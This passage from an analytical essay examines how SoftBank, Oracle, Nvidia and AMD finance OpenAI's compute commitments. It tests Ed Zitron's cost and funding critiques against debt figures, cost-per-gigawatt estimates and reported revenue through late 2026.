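SoftBank Group discloses in its 2026 annual report that it leaves asset-backed borrowing out of its net debt and subtracts the same amount from its holdings. The method is reasonable if the lenders can claim only the shares that SoftBank pledged, because SoftBank would then lose nothing else in a default. It is harder to justify for a loan that SoftBank has guaranteed.

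Adding $28 billion to both the debt and the holdings would raise the December 2025 ratio from 20.6% to between 28% and 29%. This estimate is approximate because The Economist's figure is from several months later, but SoftBank appears to have been within its 25% limit by its own definition and over it by a stricter one.

More broadly, SoftBank defends its borrowing by saying that it keeps to a stated policy. When it announced the $30 billion investment in February, it said its borrowing limits were unchanged and it would keep enough cash to repay at least two years' worth of maturing bonds. Its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, told reporters that month that SoftBank's investments were "beginning to pay off", according to Fortune (2026). SoftBank had just reported a nine-month profit of $20.7 billion, but much of it was on paper. The company revalues its OpenAI shares every quarter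 and counts the change as a gain or loss, but it cannot use gains on unsold shares to repay its loans.

### September's refinancing

The bridge loan was the most urgent problem. SoftBank had drawn $30 billion and still owed $25.9 billion, which it repaid in full on 15 September, six months early, as it had announced in SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026). It did so mostly with new borrowing. Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a two-year loan of $11.87 billion from about 20 banks, more than the $10 billion SoftBank had sought. That loan, the $10 billion loan against OpenAI shares and the ¥1 trillion ($6.3 billion) of bonds that SoftBank sold to Japanese savers in September came to about $28 billion, slightly more than it had owed on the bridge loan.

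SoftBank still needed $10 billion for the October payment, and it now had less hope of an early OpenAI listing. Altman had just told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it was dealing with safety concerns. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on 14 September.

Ten days later investors lent SoftBank the money anyway, buying $11.1 billion of its junk bonds, most of them in dollars and the rest in euros. The dollar bonds pay 8.625% over three and a half years, 9.25% over five and a half and 9.75% over seven and a half, according to a Reuters report on KSL, *SoftBank issues $11.1 billion in bonds in OpenAI financing push*. At those rates, interest on the whole issue is about $1 billion a year. SoftBank was due to receive the money on 29 September, two days before it had to pay OpenAI.

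This is strong evidence against the idea that SoftBank needs a quick listing to keep borrowing, because the bond buyers knew that OpenAI would not list in 2026. The new borrowing also gave SoftBank more time. It no longer has the large loan that was due by March 2027, the new bank loan runs until September 2028, and the first of the dollar bonds matures in 2030. A weaker form of Zitron's argument still holds. SoftBank has replaced one debt with others without reducing what it owes by much, and every year without a listing adds to the interest. Huxiu reports that SoftBank's interest costs in the second quarter of 2026, before any of the September borrowing, were already ¥147 billion (roughly $930 million) higher than a year earlier. SoftBank also has about ¥1.5 trillion of older bonds to repay within two years.

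### The autumn loss and OpenAI's new valuation

In November SoftBank reported a net loss of $7 billion for July to September, its first quarterly loss in nearly two years, when analysts had expected a small profit. The loss included $3.7 billion on power-generation equipment for data centre projects in the United States. Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026), a Dow Jones report, cites the Wall Street Journal's finding that SoftBank had reserved far more power plant turbines than it could use. Goto said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment and now had to reassess whether it had bought the right things. Falling valuations of other companies, such as the online retailer Coupang, added to the loss. SoftBank's shares had fallen by more than half since their peak in June.

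The loss therefore reflects SoftBank's judgement as a builder more than the value of its OpenAI stake, which has continued to rise on paper. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing CNBC, reported that two days after the results OpenAI had raised $15 billion at that valuation. At that price, SoftBank's 13% is worth about $160 billion, two and a half times what it paid. In July Zitron had cited a New York Times report that OpenAI was hesitating to list for fear of being valued at less than $1 trillion. Private investors have now valued it well above that, but a sale of $15 billion in new shares is limited evidence of what the market would pay for SoftBank's $160 billion stake.

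Analysts at the investment bank Macquarie still considered SoftBank's balance sheet resilient, but warned that its many AI holdings had made the company more sensitive to falls in AI shares. Its margin loans on Arm shares add to that risk, because the lenders could demand money just as SoftBank's other assets were losing value.

Goto said in November that this was not the time to invest aggressively, citing falling share prices and rising borrowing costs. OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, according to Huxiu, so SoftBank's caution would matter a great deal if OpenAI had no other backers. But SoftBank's $30 billion was only about a quarter of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in its round of early 2026. Zitron had written in April 2025 that "nobody else is willing to" fund OpenAI.

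## Can the Oracle, Nvidia and AMD agreements be paid for and built?

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's own suppliers became its next backers. Its agreements with Oracle, Nvidia and AMD were far larger than anything SoftBank had promised. Zitron added them up and concluded that OpenAI needed about a trillion dollars over four years, and that what it had ordered could not be built in time.

### Who pays whom

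Under the Oracle agreement, OpenAI is to rent computing power for about $300 billion over roughly five years, an average of $5 billion a month. Oracle has to obtain the buildings and chips before it collects the rent. The Wall Street Journal reported the contract in September 2025, just after a $317 billion rise in Oracle's remaining performance obligations (contracted revenue not yet recognised) had sent its shares up by more than 39% in a day. Zitron's *Oracle and OpenAI Are Full Of Crap* called the contract "impossible for either party to fulfill", arguing that OpenAI lacked the money and Oracle the data centres.

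Under a letter of intent from the same month, Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, its customer, in exchange for shares. It would invest the money in stages, as OpenAI deployed each of 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems.

AMD offered OpenAI shares instead of cash. OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of chips, and AMD gave it warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) for up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI can use the warrants in stages as it installs the chips. Zitron pointed out in *The AI Bubble's Impossible Promises* that OpenAI "doesn't get a dollar" from this and still has to pay for the chips and the data centres. The warrants are in effect a discount on the chips that grows as AMD's share price rises.

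Zitron objects to circular deals because they let a supplier create its own sales. In his plainest example, Nvidia planned to put $2 billion into a new company that would borrow more, buy Nvidia's chips and rent them to Elon Musk's xAI for five years. For OpenAI, Zitron put the cost of chips for one gigawatt at $20 billion, so Nvidia's $10 billion would have covered half the price. OpenAI would still have had to get the other half, and the cost of the buildings, from customers, investors or lenders. The Oracle contract is not circular in this sense, since Oracle was not funding OpenAI.

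Nvidia took a $30 billion stake in OpenAI in early 2026 instead of investing the $100 billion, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Zitron had stressed from the start that the deal was not final, and he was right to distrust the $100 billion figure.

The circular financing then took another form in August 2026, when Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease in Ohio. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) had put the possible guarantee at $250 billion. In exchange for the guarantee, Nvidia became the campus's only chip supplier (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*). Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in the developer, SB Energy (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*).

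The stake and the guarantee expose Nvidia to as much as $135 billion, more than the original pledge, although it may never have to pay on the guarantee. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose a large customer and the value of its stake just as the guarantee came due.

### What a gigawatt costs

In *OpenAI Needs A Trillion Dollars In The Next Four Years*, published in September 2025, Zitron used the Abilene site to estimate the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity. Crusoe's joint venture was spending $15 billion on buildings for 1.2 gigawatts, or $12.5 billion a gigawatt. The eight buildings were to hold 50,000 chips each, or about 333,333 chips a gigawatt. At $60,000 each, those chips would cost $20 billion, bringing the total to $32.5 billion a gigawatt. The 10 gigawatts needed to unlock all of Nvidia's $100 billion would therefore cost $325 billion, with $125 billion going to buildings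 and $200 billion to chips. Zitron accepted that partners would provide some of the money, but thought OpenAI was still responsible for making sure it was raised.

A month later his estimate was $50 billion a gigawatt, according to *OpenAI Needs $400 Billion In The Next 12 Months*, a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. Much of the difference could come from whether a gigawatt refers to a site's total power or only the power for its computing equipment. Computing equipment accounts for about 824 megawatts of Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts, so the same $39 billion of buildings and chips works out at $47 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment.

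| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Zitron, September 2025 | $32.5 billion | Buildings and chips, by whole-site power |
| The same costs, recalculated | $47 billion | Buildings and chips, by computing equipment |
| Zitron, October 2025 | $50 billion | Buildings and chips |
| TD Cowen, cited by Zitron in April 2026 | $44 billion | Buildings and equipment, by computing equipment |
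| Nvidia, August 2026 | $50 billion | Nvidia's revenue only |

The last row comes from *英伟达：OpenAI承诺2030年前部署约12吉瓦英伟达AI算力* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻. Nvidia expects OpenAI to have about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by 2030 and says this could bring Nvidia about $600 billion in revenue. That is $50 billion a gigawatt, not including the cost of buildings, so Zitron's first estimate was too low for the chips OpenAI will be buying, and his second may be too low as well.

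Zitron also estimated that a gigawatt of data centre capacity takes 2.5 years to build, and this has held up well. Workers began clearing land at Abilene in May 2024, and 27 months later Oracle had delivered three quarters of the site. But builders can work on several sites at once, so ten gigawatts need not take much longer than one if there is enough money, power and labour. OpenAI can also put new chips into data centres that somebody else began years earlier.

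### The $400 billion year

In October 2025 Zitron claimed that OpenAI needed about $400 billion within 12 months. By then OpenAI had also made an agreement with the chip designer Broadcom and planned 33 gigawatts in total. The first gigawatt under each of the Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom agreements was due within about 18 months, but OpenAI had not disclosed where any of these would be built, according to daily.dev. At $50 billion each, those three gigawatts would cost $150 billion, less than half of the $400 billion.

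OpenAI raised far less than that. Over the following year, its investors put in or committed about $145 billion, including SoftBank's $22.5 billion payment in December 2025 and the $122 billion round of early 2026. OpenAI still did not run out of money. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about a ninth of Zitron's figure. The total is lower because Oracle and other companies were paying for most of the construction, and because the new capacity was not built on the schedule he assumed.

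AMD began shipping its new MI455X chips in volume in the third quarter of 2026, and the first racks are running at OpenAI and several other customers, according to 杨's report on AMD's November earnings call, *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量* (2026). But AMD's sales suggest that a full gigawatt for OpenAI by the end of the year is very unlikely. Its data centre business took in $8.5 billion in the third quarter. Even if all the growth AMD forecasts for the fourth quarter came from data centres, that business would take in about $21 billion over the half-year, from all customers and including ordinary processors. Nvidia expects about $50 billion from each gigawatt, more than twice that total, and even at Zitron's older figure of $20 billion, the chips for one gigawatt would account for nearly all of it. AMD expected OpenAI's deployment to build up through 2027, according to The Straits Times' *AMD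 says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026).

Nvidia's first gigawatt is harder to trace. According to *英伟达披露Vera Rubin最新进展，芯片已交付OpenAI等企业* (郑, 2026), OpenAI received some of Nvidia's new Vera processors in June 2026, and by July full racks of the Vera Rubin system were running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. All four have agreements to supply OpenAI with compute, but the running racks could amount to a few megawatts or several hundred. Zitron wrote that OpenAI could not build a gigawatt for AMD by late 2026, and he appears to have been right, though AMD has kept its promise if the suppliers promised only to begin by then.

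Before publishing his trillion-dollar estimate, Zitron asked Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, whether there was enough capital for the 17 gigawatts OpenAI had promised by then. Luria said of course not, but that there was enough to carry on for "a little while longer". Zitron took this as support for his view that the money did not exist. The second half of Luria's answer has been the better prediction so far, since investors and lenders were still paying 14 months later.

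OpenAI's commitments have kept growing. In April 2026, Zitron listed commitments of $250 billion to Microsoft, $138 billion to Amazon, $22.4 billion to CoreWeave and $20 billion to the chipmaker Cerebras, besides the $300 billion to Oracle, for a total of about $730 billion. He thought OpenAI would have to raise at least $200 billion in three years to keep up. Fortune (2025) reported a similar estimate from analysts at the bank HSBC, who expected a funding shortfall of $207 billion by 2030.

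### Oracle's side of the bargain

Oracle is taking a large risk because it spends the money years before OpenAI finishes paying. By Zitron's count in April 2026, Oracle had taken on over $100 billion of debt and sold $20 billion of shares, and its latest accounts showed negative cash flow of $24.7 billion. Another $38 billion for sites in Texas and Wisconsin was off-balance-sheet project financing. Nearly all of this was for one customer, OpenAI, which expected to lose $167 billion by the end of 2028. Zitron added that Larry Ellison probably had more than $20 billion of personal loans secured on Oracle shares, so his lenders would make demands too if the share price collapsed.

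Zitron put the cost of Oracle's 7.1 gigawatts for OpenAI at about $340 billion. He cited TD Cowen's estimate of $44 million a megawatt, made up of $30 million for computing equipment and $14 million for construction, but at that rate the total would be about $312 billion. His $340 billion total instead matches the figure of about $48 million a megawatt that he derived from sources at Abilene, who told him that the first two buildings would probably cost more than $10 billion to finish.

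At that price, all eight buildings at Abilene would cost a little over $40 billion, compared with Zitron's figure of more than $58 billion. He seems to have multiplied a cost per megawatt of computing equipment by the power of the whole site. If his 7.1 gigawatts is also the power of whole sites, the total at TD Cowen's prices would be closer to $215 billion.

Whether Oracle can make money at Abilene depends on which estimate of its spending is right. Zitron expected the site to bring in about $10 billion a year, and Oracle had estimated rent and electricity at $2.14 billion, which leaves just under $8 billion a year. Oracle would need more than seven years to recover $58 billion, but about five years, roughly the length of the contract, to recover $40 billion. If the developer pays for the buildings and Oracle buys only the equipment, for about $25 billion, it would need a little over three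 years. Interest, staff and repairs would lengthen all of these periods.

Nvidia releases a better chip every year, and Zitron expected the chips at Abilene to be obsolete long before Oracle had repaid its debts. As evidence, he cited the fall in the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip from $8 an hour in 2023 to about $2 in 2024.

In September 2026, Oracle's co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, told analysts that customers had renewed or taken over every expiring chip contract that quarter at prices 20% above the original ones, and that most of those chips were at least four years old, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026). This is good evidence against the idea that chips become worthless within a few years. But it comes from a period of shortage and probably covers a small number of chips, because Oracle's AI rental business was much smaller four years ago. Nobody yet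 knows what hundreds of thousands of Blackwell chips will rent for in 2031, especially if OpenAI no longer wants them.

The rest of Oracle's results were strong. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) reports that cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121% from a year earlier to $7.4 billion, and Oracle (2026) reports that earnings per share rose 55%. In September 2025 Oracle had forecast $32 billion of cloud infrastructure revenue for the fiscal year ending in May 2027, and it is already close to that pace. Zitron had written that Oracle could not possibly supply OpenAI with $70 billion of compute in that year. Oracle had never forecast this. Its $73 billion forecast was for the following year and covered all customers.

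Oracle is still spending more than it earns. Its capital spending in the quarter was $28.5 billion, and its free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion. It plans capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion for the full year, but expects to fund at most $70 billion of that itself, with customer prepayments and similar arrangements covering the rest. It signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the quarter that require no extra capital from Oracle. Magouyrk also said that possible delays in New Mexico and Wisconsin would not affect the year's forecasts.

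Oracle may also depend less on OpenAI than it did. Zitron assumed in 2025 that OpenAI would provide 78% of Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue. Oracle now reports $664 billion of remaining performance obligations, and OpenAI accounts for less than half of that unless it has signed for more since its $300 billion contract. That contract is still a very large commitment for a company that loses money.

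### The argument from revenue

Most of Zitron's critics accept that OpenAI's commitments are huge but argue that its revenue is growing fast enough to make them plausible. Kelsey Piper made this case in spring 2026 in The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*. She wrote that an argument about a bubble "simply must turn on revenue projections", and that Zitron had stopped making such an argument. In 2024 he could say that few businesses used AI and that it was not getting better or cheaper. By 2026 neither was true, and OpenAI was reporting $2 billion of revenue a month.

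Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) found that expert forecasters had predicted combined annualised revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Zitron had been further off than most. In September 2025 he said the generative AI industry had "already begun to contract" and put the world market for AI compute at about $40 billion a year. Oracle's cloud infrastructure business alone now brings in nearly $30 billion a year.

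Zitron doubts that the agreements can be paid for, partly because he thinks the revenue figures are false. Piper quotes him betting that OpenAI counts free usage as sales and admitting that he had no proof. He also suspected Anthropic's figures because his own estimate of its 2025 revenue was only $3.6 billion. Luu recounts that the journalist Timothy B. Lee checked the spreadsheet behind that estimate and found that Zitron had left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two autumn months as one. Correcting these errors eliminated the discrepancy.

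Zitron has a better answer about where the demand comes from. In *The AI Demand Bubble*, published on Where's Your Ed At, he argues that most of the large technology companies' capital spending exists to serve OpenAI and Anthropic, and cites a Microsoft executive's testimony that the OpenAI relationship had cost Microsoft more than $100 billion. If he is right, a cloud company's order book is weak evidence of wider demand, because much of it depends on those two customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own sales to businesses and individuals are a separate matter, and those have grown.

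Piper also objects that Zitron contradicts himself by warning both that companies are building too much and that they are not building what they announced. In Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, for example, he reported that only 33% of announced US data centre capacity was under development. Both warnings can be right for Oracle, which has to pay interest on its debt even if delays keep the buildings from earning anything. Delays do help OpenAI, which owes less rent if less capacity arrives.

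The revenue argument became harder to make for OpenAI in December 2026. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal target. Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*), but costs had also risen, and OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. According to Huxiu, OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year. It had also cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and was struggling to fill the round.

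Some of the missing growth has gone to competitors. Huxiu puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. Strong demand for AI might therefore rescue Oracle but not OpenAI, because Oracle could rent its data centres to another company.

Two flat months are too few to show that OpenAI has stopped growing, and the company is in no immediate danger. A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash, it would last about three years at OpenAI's expected 2027 cash burn of $40 billion. But the Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's revenue at its current rate, and the largest payments are still to come. In its September 2025 forecast, Oracle expected cloud infrastructure revenue to more than double in the fiscal year that begins in June 2027. By then, OpenAI will need either much higher sales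 or investors willing to cover the difference.
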